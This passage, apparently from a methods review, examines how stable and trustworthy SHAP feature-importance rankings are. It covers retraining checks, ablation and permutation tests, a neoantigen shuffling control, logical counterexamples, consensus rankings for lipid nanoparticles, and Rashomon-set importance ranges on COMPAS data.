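Averaging can't remove the uncertainty from having only one dataset. When Caraker and colleagues varied both the simulated data and the training randomness, differences between datasets accounted for 74% of the remaining variation in DASH's importances. A ranking that barely changes between training runs may therefore still change with new data.

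In theory, DASH reports a tie between two features that play the same role, because each comes first equally often. In practice, their averages are almost never exactly equal, so someone has to decide when a gap is too small to count. Ranking close pairs consistently also takes many models. For the perimeter and area of the tumour cells, Caraker and colleagues estimate that about 120 models would bring the flip rate between averaged rankings down to 5%. They also report a rate of zero with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because they had only 50 models in total and so every selection of 50 was the same. Their formula suggests a rate of about 14%.

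Averaging makes the ranking stable, but it produces ties and requires training many models. The averaged ranking also doesn't explain any particular model. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of the rejected applicants had a main reason for refusal that depended on which of 25 XGBoost models was used. DASH gave each applicant one stable reason, but a lender that uses a single model has to explain what that model did. Averaging suits questions about what a model family usually learns. Averaging across families also requires deciding how to weight them.

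### Finding unstable pairs

Caraker and colleagues suggest starting with a quick check on a single tree ensemble, which compares how often the trees split on each feature. On the tumour data, 94% of the pairs it flagged were unstable, but it found only 27% of the unstable pairs. A clean result is therefore weak evidence of stability, and the check doesn't work for neural networks. Retraining is more reliable and works for any model family:

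1. Retrain each model at least 25 times, with a new random seed and a new resample of the training rows each time. Keep the background data and explained rows fixed.
2. Check that the retrained models make different predictions. With XGBoost's default settings, changing only the seed can produce identical models. The sample code in *The Attribution Impossibility* has this problem and would report every pair as stable.
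3. For each pair of features that matters to the conclusion, count how many models put them in each order. Include pairs with low correlation, since these can flip too.
4. Explain one fixed model several times with new background samples, and with new samples of coalitions if the explainer uses them. If the pair flips about as often as it did across retrained models, the explainer needs more samples.
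5. Give the two features a shared rank if more than, say, 10% of the models reverse their order, and report the percentage.

Caraker and colleagues use a test statistic in place of the count in the third step. For M retrained models, it is

$$Z=\frac{|\bar d|}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where d̄ is the average difference between the two features' importances and s is its standard deviation across models. They treat a pair as stable if Z is at least 1.96, and say that at most about 2.5% of models will then reverse it. That would be true only for M = 1. By their own formula, the reversal rate is about Φ(−Z/√M), which at Z = 1.96 is 19% for five models and 35% for 25.

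Z measures how strongly the retrained models support the average order, while the count shows how far to trust a single model's order. Suppose the average difference is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.10. With 25 models, Z is 2, so the first feature is probably more important on average, but about a third of single models would still rank it second. Training more models would increase Z, but it wouldn't change that fraction or show that the order holds in a new sample.

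A researcher comparing a forest with a network should run this check on both. If a pair of predictors has one order in nearly all the forests and the opposite order in nearly all the networks, that is strong evidence of a difference between the model families.

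## Testing attributions by removal, retraining and shuffling

A feature can rank first in every retrained copy of a model and still be useless for predicting new cases. SHAP values describe which features move a model's output, and a model that has memorised its training rows may respond strongly to noise. To find out whether a highly ranked feature helps the model predict, a researcher has to remove it and measure the change in accuracy.

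### Deletion, permutation importance and ablation

There are several ways to take a feature away, and they answer different questions.

| Question | Test | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Does the fitted model's output move when the feature changes? | Deletion | Replace the feature's values and measure the change in the predictions |
| Does the fitted model's accuracy depend on the feature? | Permutation importance | Shuffle the feature among held-out rows and measure the rise in error |
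| Can a retrained model do without the feature? | Ablation, or leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) | Retrain without the feature and measure the rise in error on held-out rows |

Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for measuring feature importance, write permutation importance and ablation as

$$\text{PFI}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(\tilde X_j,X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

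$$\text{LOCO}_j=\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f_{-j}(X_{-j}))\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[L(Y,f(X))\bigr]$$

where L is the loss, X̃ⱼ is the shuffled feature, X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features, and f₋ⱼ is the model retrained without feature j.

Suppose an outcome equals a + b plus noise. The data also contain an exact copy of a and an irrelevant feature n. The features a, b and n are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The fitted model is f = a + b + 0.5n, which doesn't use the copy and includes n only because it overfit the noise. The table uses squared error and assumes that a model retrained without a uses the copy instead.

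| Feature | Deletion (average change in output) | Permutation importance | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy of a | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.80 | 2 | 1 |
| n | 0.40 | 0 | −0.25 |

Because this model is linear, the deletion column also gives the mean absolute marginal SHAP values, so SHAP gives n half the importance of a and b. Shuffling n doesn't change the error, because a shuffled n adds exactly as much error as the original, and retraining without n improves the model. Ablation gives a and its copy zero importance each, although removing both would harm the model as much as removing b. Features that can replace each other should therefore be ablated as a group as well as individually.

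Deletion and permutation importance test one fitted model, while ablation retrains without a feature to test how well the learning algorithm does with the remaining data. A deletion test like the one in the freight study can confirm that a model responds to its top features, but not that a model retrained without them would perform worse. Permutation importance, like marginal SHAP, relies on off-distribution inputs. A conditional version avoids them, but it would score feature a at zero here because the copy determines a's value.

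Shapley values can differ from ablation results even when both are based on retrained models. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, give an example in which X₂ is X₁ plus noise, X₃ is X₂ plus noise, and the outcome is X₃ plus noise, with each step adding a variance of 1. X₁ and X₂ add no information once X₃ is known, so ablating either one doesn't reduce the explained variance. But Shapley values average over every order in which the features can be added, and X₁ and X₂ can increase the explained variance when added before X₃. The resulting Shapley values are 0.33 for X₁, 0.83 for X₂ and 1.83 for X₃. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also warns that Shapley values based on the reduction in loss can give irrelevant features some importance.

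Zheng and Raskutti score each feature by its minimum contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, instead of the average that Shapley values use. The minimum is zero for any feature that is redundant given the rest. They add that ablation, which tests for redundancy directly, can become unreliable when features depend strongly on one another.

### A cancer-vaccine study with 173 genes and 199 peptides

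*Benchmarking Machine-Learning Classifiers for Neoantigen Immunogenicity Prediction and the Limits of SHAP* (González, 2026) compared SHAP with ablation across twelve model families. Neoantigens are peptides (protein fragments) that carry a tumour's mutations. Personalised cancer vaccines use them to direct the immune system at the tumour, but only some provoke an immune response. The data covered 199 peptides: 129 that had provoked a response and 70 that had not.

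The models used seven features, including the type of tumour, the gene the peptide came from (one of 173), and the HLA allele (one of 31). HLA molecules display peptides on the surface of a cell, and the allele, or inherited variant, determines which peptides they can display.

González used the same explainer for every model family, measured SHAP values in units of probability, and replaced each category as a whole. This rules out most of the explainer mismatches that can distort a comparison. The table shows each feature's share of the total mean absolute SHAP value, and the balanced accuracy with and without the gene. Balanced accuracy is the average accuracy across the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5.

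| Model | Gene's SHAP share | HLA's SHAP share | Accuracy, all features | Accuracy without gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | 81.7% | 8.4% | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Neural network | 71.8% | 13.0% | 0.709 | 0.724 |
| Support vector machine | 70.7% | 12.7% | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Linear model, stochastic gradient descent | 69.1% | 13.5% | 0.735 | 0.737 |
| Logistic regression | 68.7% | 14.3% | 0.728 | 0.735 |
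| Nearest neighbours | 20.4% | 23.2% | 0.633 | 0.622 |
| AdaBoost | 3.7% | 47.9% | 0.729 | 0.737 |
| Random forest | 2.1% | 48.2% | 0.730 | 0.722 |
| Extremely randomised trees | 1.5% | 48.0% | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| Decision tree | 0.0% | 59.7% | 0.715 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | 0.0% | 39.6% | 0.718 | 0.718 |
| LightGBM | 0.0% | 36.9% | 0.702 | 0.713 |

The gene dominated the attributions in the five model families that give every category its own weight, but had little importance in the tree-based models. Yet removing it lowered the mean balanced accuracy only from 0.719 to 0.714, and six families scored higher without it. Removing both the gene and HLA lowered the mean to 0.629 and reduced accuracy in every family. With HLA alone, the mean was 0.686.

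Only three genes occur more than twice in the data, and 153 of the 199 peptides come from a gene that no other peptide shares. A linear model can give such a gene whatever weight best fits its one peptide. That weight strongly affects the prediction for that peptide but doesn't help predict peptides from other genes. González computed the SHAP values on the same 199 peptides used to fit the models, where the memorised weights have their full effect. On held-out peptides, the gene feature's share of the SHAP importance would probably be much smaller, since the model has no weight for a gene absent from the training data.

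The trees had less opportunity to memorise. The decision tree had to keep at least five peptides in every leaf, so the only gene it could split on was TP53, which six peptides share. LightGBM had to keep ten, so it could not split on any gene. These settings, rather than trees as such, may therefore explain part of the contrast between families. They can't explain all of it, because AdaBoost had no such minimum and still gave the gene only 3.7%.

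### The shuffling control

To test whether the gene's SHAP share reflected real information, González compared it with the share of a gene column known to be meaningless:

1. For each family, choose the settings that cross-validation selected most often, fit the model to all 199 peptides, and compute each feature's share of the total mean absolute SHAP value.
2. Shuffle the gene, HLA and tumour columns among the peptides. Every category keeps its frequency but loses its connection to the outcome. The outcomes and the other four features stay where they were.
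3. Refit the model and compute the shares again.
4. Repeat the shuffling and refitting five times, then divide each feature's real share by its average share after shuffling.

A ratio near 1 means that the real column received about as much importance as a shuffled one. HLA's ratio was 1.00 in logistic regression, 1.04 in linear discriminant analysis, 0.98 in the linear model fitted by stochastic gradient descent, 0.95 in nearest neighbours and 1.01 in the neural network. It was 1.45 in the support vector machine, but González drew no conclusion from that model because its results varied implausibly little between shuffles. In the tree-based models, the ratio ranged from 2.31 to 4.30 and averaged 3.01.

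This is good evidence that memorisation alone can produce a gene share of 70% or 80%, but it doesn't show that genes carry no information about immune response. A model that can memorise nearly every peptide by its gene would give the gene column a large share whether or not genes were informative. The argument that the gene is uninformative depends on the ablation, which shows only that these models could not use the gene with 199 peptides.

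The control can miss a useful feature, such as HLA. In linear discriminant analysis, HLA's SHAP share was no higher than that of its shuffled version. But after the gene had been removed, removing HLA as well lowered that model's accuracy from 0.713 to 0.649. This may be because shares must add up to 100%, so a large share for a memorised gene leaves only a small share for the other features. Shuffling one column at a time and comparing SHAP values as well as shares would make the control easier to interpret.

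Five shuffles are also too few for a significance test. Even if the real share beats all five shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/6, because under the null hypothesis each of the six is equally likely to rank first. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffles.

The accuracies are imprecise too. Linear discriminant analysis lost 0.047 in accuracy without the gene, equivalent to misclassifying about seven more of the 70 peptides that provoked no response. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 across the five test folds, so the loss could easily be due to chance, but the gene could still make a real contribution. Averaging over the twelve model families reduces the imprecision less than it seems to, because they all learned from the same peptides.

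González recommends this control whenever a study reports SHAP values for a feature with many categories in a small sample. González also says the problem can't arise with target encoding, which replaces each category with its rate of positive outcomes in the training data, but that seems too strong. Unless the software computes the rate from other rows or pulls it towards the overall average, a gene that occurs once would get a code equal to its own peptide's outcome, which would make memorising even easier.

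### Confidence intervals for mean absolute SHAP

A confidence interval for a feature's importance covers only the sources of variation that went into it.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | What the interval then describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rows explained | Spread of the SHAP values over rows | This fitted model |
| Background rows and coalitions | Repeat the explanation with new samples | This fitted model |
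| Random seeds | Retrain on the same rows | The algorithm on this dataset |
| Training data | Retrain on resampled rows | The algorithm on datasets of this size |

Many papers that report an interval base it on the spread over rows, which can be very misleading on its own. Suppose feature A's mean absolute SHAP value exceeds feature B's by 0.005, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.05 over rows. With 10,000 rows, the standard error is 0.0005, so the difference looks conclusive. But if the difference has a standard deviation of 0.01 across retrained models, about 31% of those models will rank B first, no matter how many rows are explained.

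Retraining on resampled rows covers more, but the training sets overlap, so their results are not independent. Burk and colleagues use a correction by Nadeau and Bengio for measures based on loss. For J random splits, it multiplies the variance of the results by

$$\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

in place of 1/J. With 25 splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, this makes the interval 1.9 times as wide. Studies have evaluated the correction for permutation importance, but Burk and colleagues note that nobody has specifically examined it for ablation. Using it for mean absolute SHAP would be a further extrapolation.

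Testing many features makes false positives more likely. Twenty-four features form 276 pairs, so if no pair differed, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 14 false positives on average. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the chance of any false positive in confirmatory work, and the expected proportion of false positives among significant results in exploratory work.

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) constructs confidence intervals for the mean absolute SHAP value of the true regression function, which gives the average outcome for each combination of features. The obvious estimate is the average of a fitted model's absolute SHAP values. For an irrelevant feature, the model's errors inflate this estimate, much as sampling error does in KernelSHAP. The resulting bias is too large for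 a valid interval unless the model's error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which flexible models can't achieve.

The method adds two corrections to this estimate, one based on errors in the predictions and one based on errors in the estimated SHAP values. The corrections need a smooth function, but the absolute value has a kink at zero, where the SHAP values of unimportant features lie. The method therefore replaces the absolute value with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows.

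The method also requires that the artificial rows created by marginal SHAP could occur in the data, so it would fail for the 14-year-old with a driving licence. A related assumption limits how much more common any combination of feature values can be in the artificial rows than in the data. For two normally distributed features, this assumption holds only if their correlation is between −0.5 and 0.5. Many medical datasets would violate it, although Whitehouse and colleagues call it mild.

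Even when they are valid, these intervals describe the predictive relationship between the features and the outcome, not the forest or the network. They suit a researcher who uses the fitted models only to learn about that relationship.

### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Marques-Silva, Huang and colleagues argue in a series of papers that even exact SHAP values can misrepresent a model. Under their logical definition, a set of features explains a prediction if fixing those features at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take, and if removing any feature from the set would break that guarantee. A feature is relevant to the prediction if it belongs to at least one such set.

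Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two yes-or-no features. The table adds the SHAP values for all four inputs, which are equally likely.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

For the input (1, 1), x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not. But x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ has 0.25. Learning x₁ before x₂ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, and learning it after x₂ lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

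Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature had the largest SHAP value for at least one input. Across all pairs of function and input, the rates are about 10% and 0.16%.

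Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) responded to the criticism that such examples involve only yes-or-no classifiers. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, they found similar cases with more classes and more feature values. They also proved that an irrelevant feature never belongs to a minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues extended the examples to continuous models.

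The counterexamples are correct, and they rule out some common readings of SHAP, including the reading that a SHAP value of zero means the model ignores the feature. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the null player axiom guarantees a value of zero for a feature that never changes the value function, but a feature that does change it can also get zero.

It is less clear whether the values are wrong, because SHAP isn't meant to measure what guarantees a prediction. In the example, learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.25 when x₁ is unknown. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites earlier work that interprets a feature's Shapley value as a measure of how far that feature suffices for the prediction across subsets of the other features. This is weaker than a guarantee, but it still concerns sufficiency.

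Averaging absolute SHAP values over rows removes the zero in the two-feature model, but x₂ still ranks first, with a mean of 0.5 against 0.25 for x₁. This is despite x₂ being relevant for only two of the four inputs, while x₁ is relevant for all of them. The ranking reflects the size of each feature's effect, and x₂ changes the output by 2 whenever x₁ = 0.

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but change the value function to 1 if a coalition of features guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, the average rank-biased overlap with the usual SHAP ranking by absolute value ranged from 0 on images of digits to 0.84 on the iris dataset. Their scores reflect whether a feature is relevant but lose information about the size of its effect. For example, suppose f = 100x₁ + x₂, both features are continuous between 0 and 1, and an output counts as unchanged if it moves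 by less than 0.01. Only the two features together guarantee the output, so each scores 0.5, although x₁ has 100 times the effect.

The logical guarantee also has to hold for every possible input, including combinations of feature values that never occur, unless the researcher checks only a sample of rows. This requirement again raises the problem of off-distribution inputs when comparing a forest with a network on real data.

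### Equal SHAP values and opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) examine what we can learn from a SHAP value about a model's behaviour near one row. Their theorem covers any method that is complete (also called efficient) and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

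Two models can give a feature the same SHAP value on a row but respond in opposite directions when that feature changes slightly. Let x be the only feature, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and consider the row x = 0.5. Compare f = x with g, which equals 1 + 3x when x is negative and 1 − x otherwise. Both models output 0.5 for this row and average 0 over the data. By completeness, the SHAP value of a single feature is the prediction minus the average prediction, so it is 0.5 for both. But a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The SHAP value doesn't reflect this difference because it depends on the average prediction, which includes the model's behavior far from the row.

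Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if a class of models includes piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, then for any behaviour near the row and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and that number as its attribution. A test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours therefore can't guarantee a better combination of error rates than random guessing.

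They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For each dataset, they picked 20 test rows and varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction. They used attributions to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but no method did well on images.

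*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem concerns highly non-linear models, which a linear summary was bound to fail to describe, and that it offers no way forward. Both criticisms seem unfair, because the model g has only two straight pieces, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on many modified inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a different impossibility result, for simple functions of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

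The theorem limits what one row's attribution can reveal. With many rows, f and g are easy to tell apart, because as x goes from 0.4 to 0.6, the SHAP value rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for f and falls from 0.6 to 0.4 for g. Interactions make such patterns harder to read, but a plot of SHAP values against feature values still contains far more information than a single number. A global ranking discards these patterns, so body-mass index could rank second in both a forest and a network while raising the predicted risk in one and lowering it in the other.

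A researcher can check this without an attribution method by raising body-mass index by two points for every patient, leaving the other features alone, and recording how each model's predictions change. The increase has to be large enough to cross some of the forest's split thresholds, or the forest will appear insensitive to body-mass index.

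## Combining rankings from many accurate models

Accurate models fitted to the same dataset usually rank its features differently. Many researchers merge these rankings into one consensus ranking. An alternative is to report how much each feature's importance varies among all the models that predict well.

### A consensus ranking for lipid nanoparticles

*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* is a typical consensus study. Lipid nanoparticles are tiny particles of fat that carry RNA medicines into cells, and most of them end up in the liver. The study collected 476 nanoparticle recipes from 81 papers and trained a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost to predict whether each recipe works mainly in the liver or in another organ. Most of the 808 features describe the structure of the ingredients, and a few give their proportions.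 The consensus ranking orders the features by their median SHAP rank across the three models.

| Consensus place | Feature | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surface descriptor 5 | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Ionizable lipid, % | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Surface descriptor 7 | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | PEG lipid, % | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Sterol, % | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | Lowest electronic-state value | 148 | 1 | 7 |
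| 7 | Molecular complexity | 735 | 9 | 6 |

The study reports substantial agreement among the models' highest-ranked features. It concludes that these features are robust predictors and not artefacts of one model.

The individual ranks show less agreement than that. Sterol percentage is the only feature in all three top tens. The forest and XGBoost share six of their top ten features, but the logistic regression shares only one with the forest and two with XGBoost. Molecular complexity ranks seventh in the consensus even though it ties with 146 other features for last place in the logistic regression, probably because the regression's penalty set all their coefficients to zero.

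The median hides such gaps because one extreme rank out of three has no effect on it. Two of the three models are tree ensembles, so any feature that ranks high in both gets a good median even if it ranks low in the logistic regression. The results of retraining the models on the top 20 consensus features fit this explanation. The forest's AUROC stayed at 0.866 and XGBoost's fell from 0.874 to 0.851, but the logistic regression's fell from 0.839 to 0.724.

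The order also depends on the rule for combining ranks. Surface descriptor 7 ranks above surface descriptor 5 in two of the three models, descriptor 5 ranks above sterol percentage in two, and sterol percentage ranks above descriptor 7 in two. A majority rule would therefore give no consistent order for these three features. The median rank puts descriptor 5 first, although most of the models rank descriptor 7 above it.

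### What agreement between families can show

Agreement between model families is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent, because models trained on the same rows share any error in those rows. Suppose a feature's estimated importance has two independent errors, one from the dataset that affects every model and one specific to the model family. If each error has a standard deviation of 0.10, a single model's total error has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging three families reduces it to 0.12, and averaging more families cannot reduce it below 0.10. Averaging over retrained models, as DASH does, has the same limit.

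Measurement error is one source of shared error. Suppose an outcome is a + b plus noise, where a and b are independent, normally distributed and equally important. The data contain exact values of a, but the recorded values of b contain as much error as signal. The best possible prediction gives a a weight of 1 and the recorded b a weight of 0.5. Their mean absolute SHAP values are 0.80 and 0.56. Every model family that predicts well will rank a first, and more accurate models will agree more closely on this ranking.

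Confounding is another source. One paper supplied 65 of the 476 nanoparticle recipes, and the study split the recipes randomly between training and test sets, so recipes from one laboratory could appear in both. A laboratory that works on delivery to the lungs may favour certain lipids and also use doses or imaging methods that affect which organ gives the strongest signal. All three models could then use the lipids as a proxy for the laboratory. Testing for this would involve holding out whole papers rather than adding a fourth model family.

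Agreement between model families can rule out an artefact peculiar to one of them. In the cancer-vaccine study, a consensus of the five families that gave each gene its own weight would have ranked the gene in question first. The tree-based models' disagreement was a useful warning, but ablation was needed to resolve it.

When two models' SHAP values are computed with the same explainer on the same scale and sampling error is small, differences between the values show that the fitted functions differ, but not which function is closer to the truth.

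New data corroborate a finding better than another model does. The nanoparticle study compares its findings with another group's experiment, which varied the proportions of fixed ingredients and was not in the training data. In one comparison, raising the ionizable lipid from 36% to 55% and cutting cholesterol from 60% to 40% lowered the liver's share of protein production from 61% to 48%. This is consistent with the models, in which more ionizable lipid is associated with delivery outside the liver. But the percentages must add up to 100, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more ionizable lipid from that of less cholesterol. In the other comparison, the ionizable lipid rose by only two points while a helper lipid rose by ten, so it provides little evidence about the ionizable lipid.

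### The range of importance over a Rashomon set

A consensus ranking usually includes one model from each family, but many other models would predict about as well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a fixed tolerance of the error of the best model or another reference model.

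Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, proposed reporting the lowest and highest importance a feature has in this set. They measure importance by model reliance, which is a model's error after scrambling the feature divided by its error before. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles. Model class reliance is the range over the Rashomon set R:

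$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in R}\text{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in R}\text{MR}(f)\Bigr]$$

They applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they fitted flexible models to predict the score itself, using records of 3,373 defendants in Florida. Among models with errors up to about 10% above the reference model's, reliance on race and sex together ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, while reliance on age, number of prior offences and type of charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model in the class therefore relied more on the second group of variables, a stronger conclusion than any single model could support. However, the 95% confidence intervals for the two ranges, 1.00 to 1.73 and 1.62 to 3.96, overlap slightly.

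Applying these ranges to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains at least one good model that relies on the variables as much as COMPAS does. In simulations, Fisher and colleagues fitted linear models to increasingly curved relationships. The ranges covered the true reliance when the curvature was moderate but not when it was strong. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. These failures are a good reason to include more than one model family.

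Separate importance ranges for each feature can mislead when features can replace each other. Suppose x₁ and x₂ have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the outcome is their average plus noise with a variance of 1. Consider all models of the form wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂. Their squared error exceeds the best possible by 0.2(w − ½)², so with a tolerance of 5%, every w from 0 to 1 is acceptable. The mean absolute marginal SHAP value of x₁ then ranges from 0 to 0.8, and so does that of x₂. Each range includes 0, which suggests that the feature may be dispensable, but the two importances always add up to 0.8, so every model uses at least one of them.

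Dong and Rudin (2019), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, keep this information by recording the importances of all features together for each model in the set. The resulting cloud has one point per model, and the researcher plots it for two features at a time. A downward slope, as in the example above, means the features can replace each other. An upward slope means one matters only when the other does.

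Dong and Rudin illustrate the idea with a thought experiment about reoffending. Suppose people who have committed crimes before are more likely to reoffend, whatever their race or age, but courts are more likely to convict people who are young or black. An accurate model could then rely mainly on race, age or prior convictions. The cloud would show that race is important only in models where the other two are less so. Someone who fitted only one model, which used race, might wrongly conclude that race is needed to predict reoffending.

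Ning, Ong and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley variable importance clouds for interpretable machine learning*, built such clouds from SAGE values, which divide a model's predictive performance among its features. They used 350 logistic regressions with losses within 5% of the best to predict deaths in intensive care from 21 variables. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, ranked 14th by mean absolute SHAP value in the best model and 13th by average importance over all 350, but it was in the top seven in 19 of them. A hospital that wanted a model based on creatinine could therefore probably use one that is nearly as accurate as the best.

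Ning and colleagues drop the minus sign from negative SAGE values for variables that are strongly correlated with others, on the hypothesis that large negative values are artefacts of the correlation. This step is questionable because a variable that makes predictions worse would then count as important.

### Comparisons that all good models share

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) suggests reporting that one feature matters more than another only if it does in every model in the Rashomon set. The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of features unranked. Requiring every model to agree also prevents circles like the one in the nanoparticle rankings, because if A ranks above B and B above C in every model, then A must also rank above C in all of them.

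The seven features in the nanoparticle table form 21 pairs, and the consensus ranking orders all of them. The partial order includes only the comparisons that hold in all three models. Surface descriptor 5 ranks above molecular complexity in the logistic regression (17 against 735), the forest (5 against 9) and XGBoost (4 against 6), so the partial order includes this comparison. It leaves out the comparison between surface descriptor 5 and ionizable lipid percentage, because surface descriptor 5 ranks higher in the logistic regression and XGBoost but not in the forest.

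Only three comparisons pass. Surface descriptor 5, ionizable lipid percentage and PEG lipid percentage all rank above molecular complexity. The three models don't support any order among the first six features.

The result depends on which models count as good. On the test set, the logistic regression's Brier score (the mean squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) was 11% higher than XGBoost's, while the forest's was only 2% higher. A common tolerance of 5% would exclude the logistic regression, leaving two models that agree on seven of the 21 pairs. But the test set had only about 96 recipes, so we can't be certain that the logistic regression is the worst of the three.

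Laberge and colleagues developed their method for SHAP values of single predictions, where they also drop any feature whose SHAP value differs in sign between good models. In a simulation, they trained five neural networks on an outcome that depended equally on x₁ and x₂, less on x₃ and not at all on x₄. For the row they explained, x₂ had a larger SHAP value than x₁ in four networks. The fifth network reversed this order and had the second-lowest test error. Averaging either the SHAP values or the ranks put x₂ first, although x₁ and x₂ play identical roles. The partial order did not rank x₁ and x₂ against each other, placed both above x₃ and dropped x₄.

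They also prove that any comparison in the partial order holds in those averaged rankings, provided all the averaged models fall within the tolerance. The same is true of median ranks, since a feature that ranks higher in every model can't have a worse median. The partial order is therefore more cautious than these consensus rankings but never contradicts them.

Widening the tolerance removes comparisons, and a wide enough tolerance removes all of them. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of comparisons that remain at each tolerance and choosing a tolerance where a slight increase would not remove many more.

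An exact method for finding the feature rankings that all accurate models share exists for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks and boosted trees, a researcher would have to train a sample of models, which can miss the models that disagree. If 5% of accurate models reverse the order of two features, five randomly chosen models will all agree on that order 77% of the time. It takes 59 models to have a 95% chance of finding at least one reversal.

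### CASHomon sets

Researchers can list every good model for only a few model families, and even simple families have enormous Rashomon sets. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) report in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that with ten yes-or-no features and trees up to four levels deep, the set can contain more than a trillion trees. Their algorithm generates the trees from best to worst, so a researcher can stop after any number and have the best ones. It is up to about 100 times faster than the previous method.

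Comparing model families requires a set that includes several of them. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, March 2026) provides one. CASH stands for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, which means choosing a model family and its settings together. A CASHomon set contains the models, from any family, whose error is within a given tolerance of the lowest error found across all families. The paper used a tolerance of 5% and included boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines, penalised linear models and two kinds of decision tree.

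Training every candidate would take too long, since there were 8,000 combinations of settings for each type of model. Their search algorithm, TruVarImp, tests only some of them:

1. Train and test a few candidates from each family.
2. Use a statistical model called a Gaussian process to predict the error of every untested candidate, with a margin of uncertainty.
3. Classify the candidates that are clearly inside or outside the tolerance. The cut-off depends on the lowest error, which is still uncertain, so the algorithm also keeps a list of candidates that could turn out to be the best.
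4. Test the candidate that would most reduce the uncertainty about the unclassified candidates and the possible best ones, then return to step 2.

On average over nine datasets, this method identified members of the set more accurately than random testing or a standard search for the single best model.

Ewald and colleagues then predicted reoffending in the COMPAS data from yes-or-no features. Every model family had members in the CASHomon set, including 178 boosted-tree models, 66 neural networks and 33 ordinary decision trees. The spread of importance differed between families. One feature, based on the number of prior offences, had an importance between 0.25 and 0.6 in most CASHomon models, on a scale where each model's top feature scores 1. In a Rashomon set of only sparse decision trees, its importance was near 0 or near 1 in most models.

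This contrast may come partly from how the data is coded. Several yes-or-no features each indicate whether the number of prior offences passes a different threshold, so they overlap heavily. A small tree can use one threshold and ignore the rest, while boosted trees can spread their splits over several. Measuring the importance of these features as a group would show how much of the contrast remains.

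The study measured permutation importance, not SHAP, so it doesn't show how much SHAP rankings vary across the set. A researcher could compute SHAP values for the same models, but boosted trees would dominate an average over the whole set because more of their sampled settings met the cut-off. Sampling a different range of settings would change those proportions. Reporting the range of SHAP values for each model family avoids this problem.

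### Allowing for unmeasured variables

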